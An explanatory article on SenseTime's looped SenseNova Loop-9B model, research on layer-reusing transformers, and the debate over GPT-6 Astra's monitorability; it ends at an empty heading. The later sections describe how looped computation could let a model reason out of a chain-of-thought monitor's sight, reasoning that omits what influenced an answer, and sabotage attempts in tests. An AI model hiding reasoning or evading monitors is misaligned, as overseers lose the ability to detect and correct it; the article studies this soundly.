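# SenseNova Loop-9B: SenseTime's open-weight model that runs its middle layers twice

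## What SenseTime released, and the basics needed to follow it

SenseNova Loop-9B is an AI model that reads text and images and writes text. The Chinese company SenseTime released it on 17 November 2026. Yicai, a Shanghai financial news outlet, reported the release that evening in a short item, *商汤科技发布SenseNova Loop-9B* (2026). The model has about nine billion parameters, which are the learned numbers it uses to compute. Models of this kind process text through a stack of layers, and most run each layer once per prediction. Loop-9B stores 32 layers but runs the middle 24 twice, so each prediction takes 56 layers of computation.

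SenseTime's announcement, *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版* (2026), presents the model as a tool for reasoning, coding, data analysis and tasks that involve calling other software. (正式版 means "official version" and distinguishes this release from an earlier preview.) Its context window, the most text it can consider at once, is 512,000 tokens, or very roughly 380,000 English words. SenseTime also says Loop-9B is competitive with Qwen3.8-27B, a model about three times its size, but TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026) notes that this claim applies only to selected benchmarks.

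Loop-9B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters (also called weights) and run them. SenseTime posted them on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, along with two kinds of quantized versions, which store numbers with fewer bits to save memory but lose some accuracy. One is an official version in AWQ, a format that cuts each weight to about four bits. The other is a set of files in GGUF, a format for programs that run models on personal computers. The GGUF files are under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Local Model Watch's *「SenseNova-Loop-9B-GGUF」ループ機構を持つマルチモーダルモデル* (2026), from a Japanese site that follows such releases. The site's companion article, *SenseNova-Loop-9B AWQ量子化版モデル* (2026), gives the same licence for the AWQ version, and SenseNova's Hugging Face page gives it for the preview. Apache 2.0 permits commercial use, modification and redistribution,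 as long as users keep the licence and attribution notices.

SenseTime has also released the code that runs the model. Any program that runs Loop-9B has to repeat the right layers in the right order, so the download includes SenseTime's own implementation, which the widely used Transformers library can load. The release does not appear to include a training dataset, training code or a technical report, and SenseTime says little about the training data beyond its broad categories, which are text, images, code and records of tool use.

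This limits what outsiders can check. In *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka values open weights because they let people outside the closed laboratories verify claims and run AI on their own hardware. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can run the finished Loop-9B and repeat SenseTime's benchmarks. But nobody outside the company can train an otherwise identical model without the repeated layers for comparison, or search the training data for the benchmark questions, which makes it harder to find out why the model performs as it does.

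### The company

Researchers from a computer-vision laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, led by Professor Tang Xiao'ou, founded SenseTime in 2014. The company became known for facial recognition, and AI Directory, a catalogue of AI products, still describes it that way. That business also led to US restrictions. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies, over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company. SenseTime rejected the accusations, postponed its share sale, and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange at the end of that month.

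SenseNova is SenseTime's family of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, and the company uses them for language, image creation, digital humans and code. Several open releases preceded Loop-9B in 2026. One was SenseNova U1, which SenseTime described as a series that understands and generates both text and images within one system, on an architecture it had introduced in March. In July, SenseTime released SenseNova-Vision, which handles tasks such as detecting objects, reading printed text and estimating depth. The release included a dataset of 50 million samples, according to TechNode's *SenseTime open sources SenseNova-Vision unified vision model* (2026), and ComfyUI Wiki's *SenseNova-Vision* (2026) links to a paper, the weights and the code. In August, SenseTime released SenseNova U1.5 Lite, an eight-billion-parameter model that edits images and generates them at 4K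 resolution, as described in TechNode's *SenseTime open sources 8B multimodal model with native 4K image output* (2026).

Loop-9B differs a little from these. It accepts images but cannot produce them, and SenseTime has aimed it at office and programming work. SenseTime does sometimes publish data and papers alongside its weights, but Loop-9B came with less documentation than SenseNova-Vision had in July.

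### One token through a small transformer

Loop-9B is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A toy version with four layers is enough to show how the design works. Suppose it receives the unfinished sentence "Water boils at one hundred". The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each of the five words is one token, and the model has to predict the sixth token, which should be "degrees".

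The model has a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary, and each row is a list of numbers. In the toy model each list has four numbers, so the row for the token "hundred" might be 0.2, −0.5, 1.0 and 0.3. These numbers are parameters, which are adjusted during training and stay fixed when people use the model. Loop-9B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and a list of 4,096 numbers for each, so one such table holds about a billion parameters. In a model that also reads images, pieces of the picture enter as lists of the same length.

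The list for "hundred" is the start of that token's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers add corrections to what is already there, earlier information can persist a long way through the stack. Each layer, or decoder layer in full, makes two corrections, one with its attention part and one with its feed-forward part.

Attention brings in information from other tokens. For every token, the layer multiplies the residual stream by three grids of weights and gets three new lists: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of "hundred" with the key of each token up to and including "hundred" itself. To compare two lists, it multiplies them number by number and adds up the products, so lists that resemble each other score high. It divides each score by the square root of the list's length, which keeps the scores in a manageable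 range. Suppose the results are 1 for "Water", 2 for "boils", 0 for "at", 1 for "one" and 0 for "hundred". A formula called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to one:

share of token i = e^(score of i) ÷ (sum of e^(score of j) over all the tokens j)

"Boils" gets about 50 percent, "Water" and "one" about 18 percent each, and the other two about 7 percent each. The layer blends the five value lists in these proportions, passes the blend through a fourth grid of weights and adds the result to the residual stream. If the result is 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.0, the stream for "hundred" becomes 0.6, −0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. In a trained model, giving "boils" this much weight could help mark the number as a temperature rather than, say, a price.

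The feed-forward part works on each token separately. In the toy model it expands the four numbers to twelve, sets any negative ones to zero and compresses the twelve back to four. Without the zeroing, the expansion and compression would amount to a single multiplication, and the extra weights would add nothing. Suppose the result is −0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The layer adds these to the stream too, so the stream leaves the layer as 0.5, −0.1, 1.0 and 0.8. Loop-9B has the same proportions, with 4,096 numbers in the stream and 12,288 in the middle of the feed-forward part.

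The next three layers each repeat the procedure on the updated streams, using their own weights. After the last layer, an output head, which is one more grid of weights, scores every token in the vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. If training has gone well, "degrees" scores near the top. One complete run through the layers and the output head is called a forward pass. To write a longer text, the software chooses a token using the scores, appends it, and starts another pass.

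The next pass can reuse some of the earlier work. A token attends only to the tokens before it, so the keys and values for "Water boils at one hundred" stay the same when "degrees" is added. The software keeps them in memory as the KV cache (K for keys, V for values). The toy model has four layers and uses four numbers for each key and each value, so it stores 32 numbers per token, or 160 after five tokens and 192 after six. This growth matters for Loop-9B because it accepts half a million tokens. To limit the growth, Loop-9B uses this full attention in only one layer out of four; the others use linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size. The cache's contents depend on the text, so it is separate from the weights and takes up additional memory.

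### Parameters, computation and depth

Each of the toy model's four layers has 160 weights. The attention part has four 4 × 4 grids, for 64 weights, and the feed-forward part has a 4 × 12 grid and a 12 × 4 grid, for 96. The four layers have 640 weights in total, not counting the vocabulary table and the output head. During a forward pass, each token goes through the four layers in sequence, and each weight is used in one multiplication per token. The layers therefore perform 640 multiplications per token, not counting the comparisons inside attention.

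A model's stored parameters determine the size of the download and the memory that the weights fill. Computation per token determines how much processor time and electricity the model uses to generate each token. Serial depth is the number of layers that have to run one after another. Multiple chips can share the work inside a layer, but no layer can start until the previous one has finished, so depth sets a minimum delay before each new token.

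Depth also limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out in one forward pass. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Danube rises. It has to identify Germany before it can identify Berlin. If the weights that link countries to capitals are in layer 20, they help only if an earlier layer has already put Germany into the residual stream. If Germany appears only at layer 25, layer 20 has already run, but running the same layers again would let layer 20 use it. The example is simplified, since trained models often spread such knowledge over many layers, but it shows why a second run with the same weights can do more than repeat the first.

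In an ordinary transformer, adding depth also adds parameters and computation, because each layer has its own weights and each weight is used once per token. Other designs make depth, parameters and computation less dependent on each other, as a few changes to the toy model show.

| Version of the toy model | Stored weights | Multiplications per token | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 640 | 640 | 4 |
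| Four more layers with their own weights | 1,280 | 1,280 | 8 |
| Every list twice as long | 2,560 | 2,560 | 4 |
| The same four layers run twice | 640 | 1,280 | 8 |
| Four feed-forward parts per layer, one in use per token | 1,792 | 640 | 4 |

Doubling the length of the lists quadruples the weights and the multiplications but doesn't change the depth. Designers tend to make larger models both wider and deeper, so all three quantities rise together, and people have come to treat the parameter count as a summary of a model's size, computation and likely ability. The last row of the table is a mixture of experts, a common design in which only some of the weights work on any one token. This saves computation but requires more storage. By contrast, running the layers twice doubles the computation and the depth without increasing the memory needed for the weights.

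Loop-9B runs the middle 24 of its 32 layers twice. In *Looped depth sharing*, Raschka counts the layers a token passes through by adding the layers before the loop, the layers in the loop times the number of passes, and the layers after it. For Loop-9B that is 4 + 24 × 2 + 4 = 56, so the model has the depth of a 56-layer model but only needs to store the weights of 32 layers.

SenseTime measures computation with its own unit, "inference-equivalent parameters" (inference means running a trained model), which counts a weight again each time the model reuses it. Loop-9B has about 14.6 billion of these, made up of the 9 billion parameters it stores and another 5.6 billion from counting the weights of its 24 middle layers a second time. Qwen3.8-27B stores three times as many parameters as Loop-9B but does only about 1.8 times as much computation per token, assuming it uses all 27 billion on every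 token.

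## The idea of reusing layers, 2018 to 2025

Loop-9B is a looped transformer, a model that reuses its layers. The design drew attention in September 2026 amid rumours about the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Raschka discusses in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). Researchers had been building such models since 2018.

### One layer, repeated

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) described a model with one half that read the input and another that wrote the output, like the translation systems of the time. Each half had only one layer, which was applied repeatedly. At every step the layer received its own previous output, plus a signal marking the token's position and the step number.

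The number of steps could be the same for every token, or the model could set it for each token, using a method that Alex Graves published in 2016. After each step, a few extra weights turn the token's list of numbers into a halting probability, which the software adds to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the token stops changing while the others continue. With a threshold of 0.99, a token that gets 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 stops after its third step. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) explains that a designer can set a high limit on steps for hard inputs and still save time on easy ones.

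The clearest gains came on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about very short stories. An ordinary transformer trained on each task separately got 15.2 percent of answers wrong on average and failed ten of the tasks. The Universal Transformer with halting got 0.21 percent wrong and failed none. It also took more steps on harder questions, averaging 2.3 when the answer depended on one fact from the story, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three.

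Results on other tasks were more mixed. After training on strings of 40 digits, the Universal Transformer copied 91 percent of the characters correctly in strings of 400, against 53 percent for an ordinary transformer. But it got only 35 percent of whole strings right, and only 2 percent of long additions. In English–German translation it scored 28.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 28.0 for the ordinary transformer, and halting made translation slightly worse. The two translation models had the same number of parameters, but the Universal Transformer used its weights several times per token and therefore did more computation. The comparison couldn't separate the benefit of repetition from that of extra computation, a problem that recurs in much of the later work.

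Dehghani and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to loop. A transformer with T layers performs T steps in sequence, however long its input is. If a task requires processing the input's elements one after another, the model will fail on inputs with more than T elements. A looped model can take more steps for a longer input without new weights.

### Sharing layers to save memory

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) had a more practical motive in *ALBERT*. Chip memory limited the size of model they could train, and chips that train a model together have to exchange updates for every parameter, which takes time. The researchers started from BERT, a Google model for tasks such as classifying text and answering questions about a passage, and made all its layers share one set of weights. ALBERT-large has 18 million parameters, compared with 334 million in BERT-large, which has the same number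 of layers and the same width. Some of the saving comes from a more compact token table.

ALBERT-large still runs 24 layers for every token, even though they share weights. It processed its training data about 1.7 times as fast as BERT-large, which the researchers attributed to less communication and fewer computations. Its average score was 82.4, compared with BERT-large's 85.2. To recover the loss, the researchers made the shared layer four times as wide, and the resulting ALBERT-xxlarge scored 88.7 with 235 million parameters. But it took about three times as long as BERT-large to train on the same amount of data. When BERT-large trained for about as many hours as ALBERT-xxlarge, it scored 87.2.

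The second argument for looping is that memory is often scarcer than computing power. On a phone or a single graphics card, it can make sense to reuse the weights that fit in memory, even though each token then takes longer.

### Looped layers against distinct layers

Lan and colleagues had also compared shared layers with distinct ones at the same depth, and the distinct layers did better on average. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) added a comparison at equal storage in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. They compared a block of k layers run L times with two ordinary models: one with k layers run once, which stores the same number of weights, and one with k × L distinct layers, which does the same amount of computation.

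On some artificial problems, distinct layers had almost no advantage over repeating one layer. When adding 32 three-digit numbers, a model with 12 distinct layers got every sum right. A single layer got none right when run once, but 99.6 percent right when run 12 times, with a twelfth of the 12-layer model's weights.

Adding eight numbers shows why reusing layers can work. A model can add them in pairs, add the four results in pairs, and then add the last two. Every round is the same operation, so one set of weights can perform all three, and doubling the quantity of numbers adds only one more round. Saunshi and colleagues proved more generally that, for a broad class of operations, a one-layer transformer can combine n elements in about log₂ n passes. They also proved that a looped model, given a little extra width and a few extra layers, can reproduce m steps of another model's chain of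 thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer) in m passes. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

The team then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The full-size model had 24 distinct layers and about a billion parameters. In the table, perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of unfamiliar text. A value of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

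| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Facts from memory | Questions about a supplied text | Mathematical word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, middle 4 run four times | 7.81 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 24 distinct layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

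Running 12 layers twice closed about a third of the gap to the 24-layer model in perplexity and fact recall. The looped model outperformed the 24-layer model on word problems and simple reasoning, such as following a chain of variable assignments. The version that repeats only the middle layers, which is closer to Loop-9B's layout, nearly matched the 24-layer model on facts but lost the advantage on word problems.

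Saunshi and colleagues could not explain why looping favours reasoning. In a further experiment, they trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed the weights of successive four-layer blocks to be similar but not identical. Its accuracy on word problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4 percent, and its perplexity hardly changed. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from similar layers following one another, even when they are not identical and so save no memory.

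### Three looped language models of 2025

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger looped model named Huginn. It has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers: two that prepare the input, a core of four that repeats, and two that produce the prediction. The core starts from random numbers, and on every pass it receives the prepared input and its own previous output. With 32 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

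The training software picked a random loop count (the number of times the repeated block runs) for each small batch of text, so that users could choose the count themselves after training. The counts averaged around 32 but were occasionally much higher. To limit memory use, the software traced errors back through only the last eight passes.

The first two training attempts failed. In the first, each pass made the tokens' lists of numbers more alike, until the model produced the same list at every position. In the second, the model learned early on to ignore its own previous output, and it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one. For the third, the team changed how the layers rescale their numbers and made the training updates smaller, then trained the model on about 800 billion tokens without serious trouble.

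On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn scored 34.8 percent with 32 passes through its core and zero with one. OLMo-7B, an openly documented model with twice the parameters and three times the training data, scored 6.1 percent, though a later OLMo model of the same size reached 61.9. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin of Huginn that ran its core only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the twin scored 1.8 percent and Huginn 9.0. But the twin did far less computation, so the comparison doesn't show whether repeating four layers is better than using the same amount of computation on distinct layers.

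In Huginn's training, every token in a batch went through the same number of passes. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added a router, a small set of weights that scores the tokens before each pass and sends on only those with the highest scores. In a model with up to three passes, every token gets the first pass, two thirds get the second and one third gets the third. Ranking the tokens requires the whole text, but later tokens don't exist yet when the model is generating text. The paper therefore added a term to the training objective that trains the router to identify high-scoring tokens one at a time.

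Their routed model, which had 167 million parameters and made up to two passes, averaged 43.1 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 42.3 percent for an ordinary model with 315 million parameters and the same training computation. Skipping passes freed enough computation to train the routed model on 27 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. When both trained on 20 billion tokens, the routed model scored 42.9 percent with a quarter less computation. Differences of less than a point are weak evidence, but the routed model also predicted unfamiliar text better. A looped model of the same size without a router predicted it worse than the ordinary model did. The largest base model in the experiments had 1.7 billion parameters, so they did not show whether routing works at the size of Loop-9B.

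*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) describes two looped models called Ouro, which researchers from ByteDance and several universities trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. That is almost ten times as many as Huginn was trained on, and close to the length of an industrial training run. One model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and the other 2.6 billion in 48, and both run the entire stack four times. The team started with eight passes but cut the number to four because the training error kept jumping. A learned exit gate, similar in purpose to the Universal Transformer's halting rule, lets tokens stop sooner.

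The larger Ouro scored 90.9 percent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, against 62.3 for Qwen3-8B, a conventional model with three times as many parameters. It scored lower than Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (74.6 against 76.6), and on the programming test HumanEval (78.7 against 84.8). Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion, so Ouro uses less memory than Qwen3-8B but not less computation. The two models were also trained on different data, and Ouro's later training stages used a large share of mathematics and code. A looped model can therefore compete with conventional ones, but it isn't clear from these scores how much of the result comes from the loop.

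### The cost in stored facts

The usual objection to looping is that distinct layers can store more facts. To test this, Zhu and colleagues invented biographies for up to 500,000 people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and a few other details, and calculated how much of this random information small models could memorise. Models with and without loops both stored about two bits per parameter. These models had between 1 million and 40 million parameters, far fewer than Loop-9B, so the ratio may not apply to it. If it does, a model with nine billion parameters could store about 18 billion bits of facts and one with 27 billion parameters about 54 billion, however many times either ran its layers.

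A companion experiment tested how well models use what they have stored. The models had to work out nested calculations in a small arithmetic system without writing down intermediate results. On the longest expressions, three layers run four times got 92.2 percent right, compared with 34.8 percent for 12 distinct layers and 11.0 percent for three layers run once. The gain from two passes was much smaller. Six layers got 20.0 percent right when run once and 35.1 percent when run twice, about the same as the 12 distinct layers.

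Earlier work supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. When Lan and colleagues shared all the weights between the layers of a smaller ALBERT model, its average score fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Sharing only the attention weights lowered the score by at most 0.7 points, so most of the drop came from sharing the feed-forward weights. Their benchmarks mostly supply the text needed to answer, which suggests that sharing can hurt more than just factual recall. Bae and colleagues found that their looped models did worse than ordinary ones at the smallest size they tried, 135 million parameters before sharing, probably because too few weights remained.

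Geiping and colleagues tested Huginn on a set of science questions with and without a relevant fact in the prompt. Including the fact raised its score from 38.2 to 49.2 percent and narrowed its gap with the later OLMo model from 8.0 points to 4.2. They concluded that Huginn reasons capably but has memorised less. But Pythia-12B, an ordinary model, gained even more from the same help, so this test is weak evidence about looping in particular. The biographies and the comparison with 24 distinct layers are better evidence, and the objection holds in both. It matters less when a model can find its facts in a document or through a search tool, because it then needs to remember fewer of them.

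### Choices for a builder

Looped models differ in which layers they repeat. The Universal Transformer and Ouro repeat all of them, but most of the evidence favours repeating only the middle layers. Geiping and colleagues cite research on ordinary transformers in which the first and last layers behave differently from the rest, while the middle ones are largely interchangeable. Bae and colleagues compared four schemes and got the best predictions by giving the first and last layers their own weights and repeating the middle layers as a group (1-2-3, 1-2-3) instead of one at a time (1-1, 2-2, 3-3). Loop-9B follows the same general plan, with four unrepeated layers at each end.

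The loop count is a compromise between accuracy, delay and memory. In the experiments of Saunshi and colleagues, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the depth:

accuracy = α × log(depth) + β

Here α and β are constants for each type of task. Each doubling of the depth therefore brings the same gain but takes twice as much added computation as the one before. The smaller Ouro levels off even more sharply. Its MMLU score was 41.2 percent after one pass, 60.4 after two, 66.7 after three and 67.5 after four. Beyond the four passes used in training, the score declined, reaching 64.5 after eight. These figures all come from one model, and a model trained for a single pass would score higher after one pass than Ouro does.

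Extra passes also enlarge the KV cache. Standard software stores separate keys and values for every pass, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, so on long texts the larger cache can offset some of the memory that looping saves on weights. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could keep only the last pass's keys and values while generating its answer, with its GSM8K score almost unchanged at 78.9 percent. Keeping only the first pass's keys and values reduced the score to 18.7 percent. Ouro still required all four sets while processing the prompt.

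A builder also has to choose between a fixed and an adaptive number of passes. With its exit gate, Ouro scored about 66 percent on MMLU using an average of 2.5 passes, close to its score with all four. Huginn can stop early without being trained to, by checking whether another pass still changes the prediction. But a token that stops early leaves no keys and values for the later passes, and other tokens may need them, so Huginn uses the most recent ones available. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, failed to improve the Ouro models further, partly because fast text-generation programs assume that every token takes the same path. Loop-9B's fixed count avoids these complications but gives up the theoretical advantage of taking more steps for longer problems, because its depth is fixed at 56 layers, just as an ordinary transformer's depth is fixed.

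Finally, a builder can train a looped model from scratch or convert an existing one. The six works above mostly used shared layers from the start of training, which lets the layers adapt to taking their own output as input but requires a full training run. Conversion reuses a finished model, whose layers were not trained to do this. A 2024 method called Relaxed Recursive Transformers converts an ordinary model into one with a shared block. Bae and colleagues say it recovers some of the lost accuracy by giving each pass a small set of extra weights. The larger Ouro was an intermediate case. After three trillion tokens of training, its developers copied the 24 looped layers to make 48 and continued training.

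## Looped models in 2026 and the dispute over hidden reasoning

In 2026 looping moved from research papers into models that companies trained for everyday use. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which appeared in July, is the first notable open-weight looped model that Raschka knows of. It comes from the AI laboratory of Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment platform. The model runs its 22 layers twice, so each token makes 44 layer passes. The layers hold about three billion parameters, and the token table and output head bring the total to about four billion.

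### Nanbeige4.2-3B and LoopVL

Nanbeige LLM Lab's *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports tests of several choices that earlier papers had left open. Training with the loop from the start worked significantly better than converting a finished model. Two passes gave the best balance, because further passes added little, slowed training and made it less stable. Sharing one KV cache between the passes halved the cache but lost some of the improvement, so the released model keeps separate keys and values for each pass. The two-pass model kept about 75 percent of a standard transformer's "token efficiency". The lab doesn't define the term, but the figure probably means that the looped model learned less from each training token. The paper gives few measurements to support these findings.

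The finished model did well for its size. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects, it scored 63.6 percent, against 53.1 for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.2 for Gemma4-12B, both of which have at least twice as many parameters. It did worse than Gemma4-12B at following complicated instructions (54.6 against 73.5). The lab reported all these figures itself.

It's hard to say how much the loop contributed. Before the later training stages, the model beat its predecessor of the same size by 7 points on GSM8K and by 16 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But the lab had also improved its training data and enlarged it to 28 trillion tokens. MMLU-Pro depends heavily on knowledge, where looping helped least in experiments by Saunshi and colleagues, so the data probably account for much of the MMLU-Pro gain.

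Most research on looping had dealt with text alone. Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LoopVL*, built a looped vision-language model whose language part has about a billion parameters. It has two stacks of 16 layers. The first stack runs three times and the second once, then the whole sequence repeats, for a total of 128 layer passes. Image pieces and words go through the loop together.

The team also trained three ordinary models on the same 140 billion tokens. In the table, MMStar covers general questions about images, MathVision math problems with diagrams, and ChartQA chart reading. Scores are in percent.

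| Model | Distinct layers | Layers run | Training computation (10²¹ operations) | MMStar | MathVision | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopVL | 32 | 128 | 2.47 | 63.5 | 38.5 | 74.5 |
| Ordinary, 1 billion | 32 | 32 | 0.92 | 55.3 | 30.6 | 51.1 |
| Ordinary, 4 billion, deep | 78 | 78 | 2.89 | 61.3 | 35.9 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary, 4 billion, wide | 32 | 32 | 2.99 | 60.5 | 33.6 | 75.6 |

LoopVL easily beat the small ordinary model, but it used 2.7 times as much computation. The deep model is a fairer comparison, since it used slightly more computation than LoopVL and had about four times as many parameters. LoopVL still scored higher on five of the eight tests, although the two models' scores were within 1.5 points of each other on five of them. These results are some of the better evidence that a loop can match distinct layers for the same computation, at least in small models with short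 training runs.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model, used recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to the report, the technique obscured some or all of the model's reasoning. The LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* recounts that The Information also compared the method to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought readable.

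The qualification got less attention than the claim. Within hours of the report, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned in *Red Alert* (2026) that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line. In China, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) incorrectly said that Astra's thinking had become completely invisible. The model, which OpenAI released on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, still writes a chain of thought.

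OpenAI's staff disputed the alarm over the looped design more than the claim that OpenAI used it. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised The Information and said that OpenAI had limited how far it used the design. Pachocki also said that the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is at most twice as deep as in GPT-4, its 2023 model. OpenAI has not published the number of layers in Astra or GPT-4, so outsiders can't convert this limit into a layer count.

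Any more specific claim about Astra is inference. The LessWrong post's guess of three or four passes is based on the assumption that a looped model starts with somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which layers repeat, whether every token gets the same number of passes, or whether the company trained the model with more passes than it now uses. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

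### Why loops could hide reasoning

Developers use chains of thought to supervise their models. A chain-of-thought monitor is a second AI system that reads the reasoning text and flags signs of harmful intent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such monitoring is valuable but fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper, as did some of Astra's current critics.

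The reasoning text is useful for monitoring because models need it to reason at length. In an ordinary transformer, a result from a late layer can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes a token and starts another forward pass. This limits how much work the model can do between two tokens, so long reasoning has to go through the text, where a monitor can read it. Korbak and colleagues explain that developers usually reward the final answer during training and leave the chain of thought alone, so the reasoning can contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answer.

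Computation inside a single forward pass leaves no such text. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Danube rises must first identify Germany. If it does so too late in its layers to then find the capital, it would have to write "Germany" before answering. A second pass through the middle layers could let it answer "Berlin" directly, and the monitor would not see the intermediate step. This is harmless in a geography question, but a model could in principle work out how to get around a safety test in the same way.

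Each added pass lets a model do more of this unwritten work per token. Adding passes is also easier than adding layers, because a looped model can sometimes use more passes than it had in training, as Huginn does, while a developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train one. Critics worried that OpenAI could raise Astra's loop count under commercial pressure, or that competitors would build models with far more passes.

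It is unclear how much depth would be dangerous. The LessWrong post cites a threshold suggested by the researcher Fabien Roger, under which a model still relies mainly on text if it does fewer than 100,000 operations in sequence without writing. A forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so a loop of that size would have to run 250 times to reach the threshold. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, considers this threshold far too lenient. So far, the number of passes in the larger looped models has fallen, from 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026.

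The limit on depth also depends on the KV cache. If each pass keeps its own keys and values, a token's first pass can use only what earlier tokens had computed by the same point. If the passes share a cache, the first pass can build on results from the end of an earlier token's last pass. Reasoning could then continue from token to token through the cache without being limited by a low loop count, even if the visible text were filler.

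### The replies, and OpenAI's own measurements

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as writing that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His bound addresses the worry about Astra's current depth. If depth is what matters, 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. But the bound doesn't cover future models, and outsiders can't check it.

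In an article translated in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, Raschka questioned the link between looping and hidden reasoning. He argued that repeating layers doesn't suppress the chain of thought, because it only adds computation before the next token, as extra ordinary layers would. Stronger models write out less reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. As an example from OpenAI's previous generation, he wrote that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 percent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody took this to mean that Sol was harder to interpret.

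He is right that a shorter chain of thought isn't evidence of a loop, though he accepts that a model that makes more passes through its layers may need fewer written steps. His argument is less reassuring about monitoring, because a shorter chain gives a monitor less to read whatever the cause.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, there was a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could judge Astra's behaviour from its chain of thought, compared with earlier models. Most of the difference from Sol arises because Astra writes shorter reasoning that often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes writes almost none. Much of the gap disappears when the two models' chains of thought are equally long, which fits Raschka's explanation. However, two of the tests still showed a gap at longer lengths. In those cases, something in the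 prompt had influenced Astra's answer, and its reasoning gave a plausible justification that didn't mention that influence.

Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it can manage this way, measured by how long a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. Astra also has more control over the reasoning it writes. When researchers told models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of chains of thought of about a thousand tokens, and Sol in 16.1 percent. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. A specialised monitor that saw its actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all attempts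 at sabotage.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that its architecture did not cause the increase in control. It doesn't say the same about the ability to work without written reasoning, which a loop should affect most. OpenAI returned to the subject in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote. Models reasoned better without text when they had lower perplexity before their later training, and some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

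So model strength is enough to explain the direction of the change, and looping may add to it. OpenAI has not published the comparison needed to measure how much looping added in Astra, which would be with an unlooped version of similar ability. Pachocki expects the decline to continue with or without changes in architecture. In an essay three days after the release (Pachocki 2026, *An Alien Mind*), he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing", a line that *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes as a cause for alarm.

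### What successive loops compute

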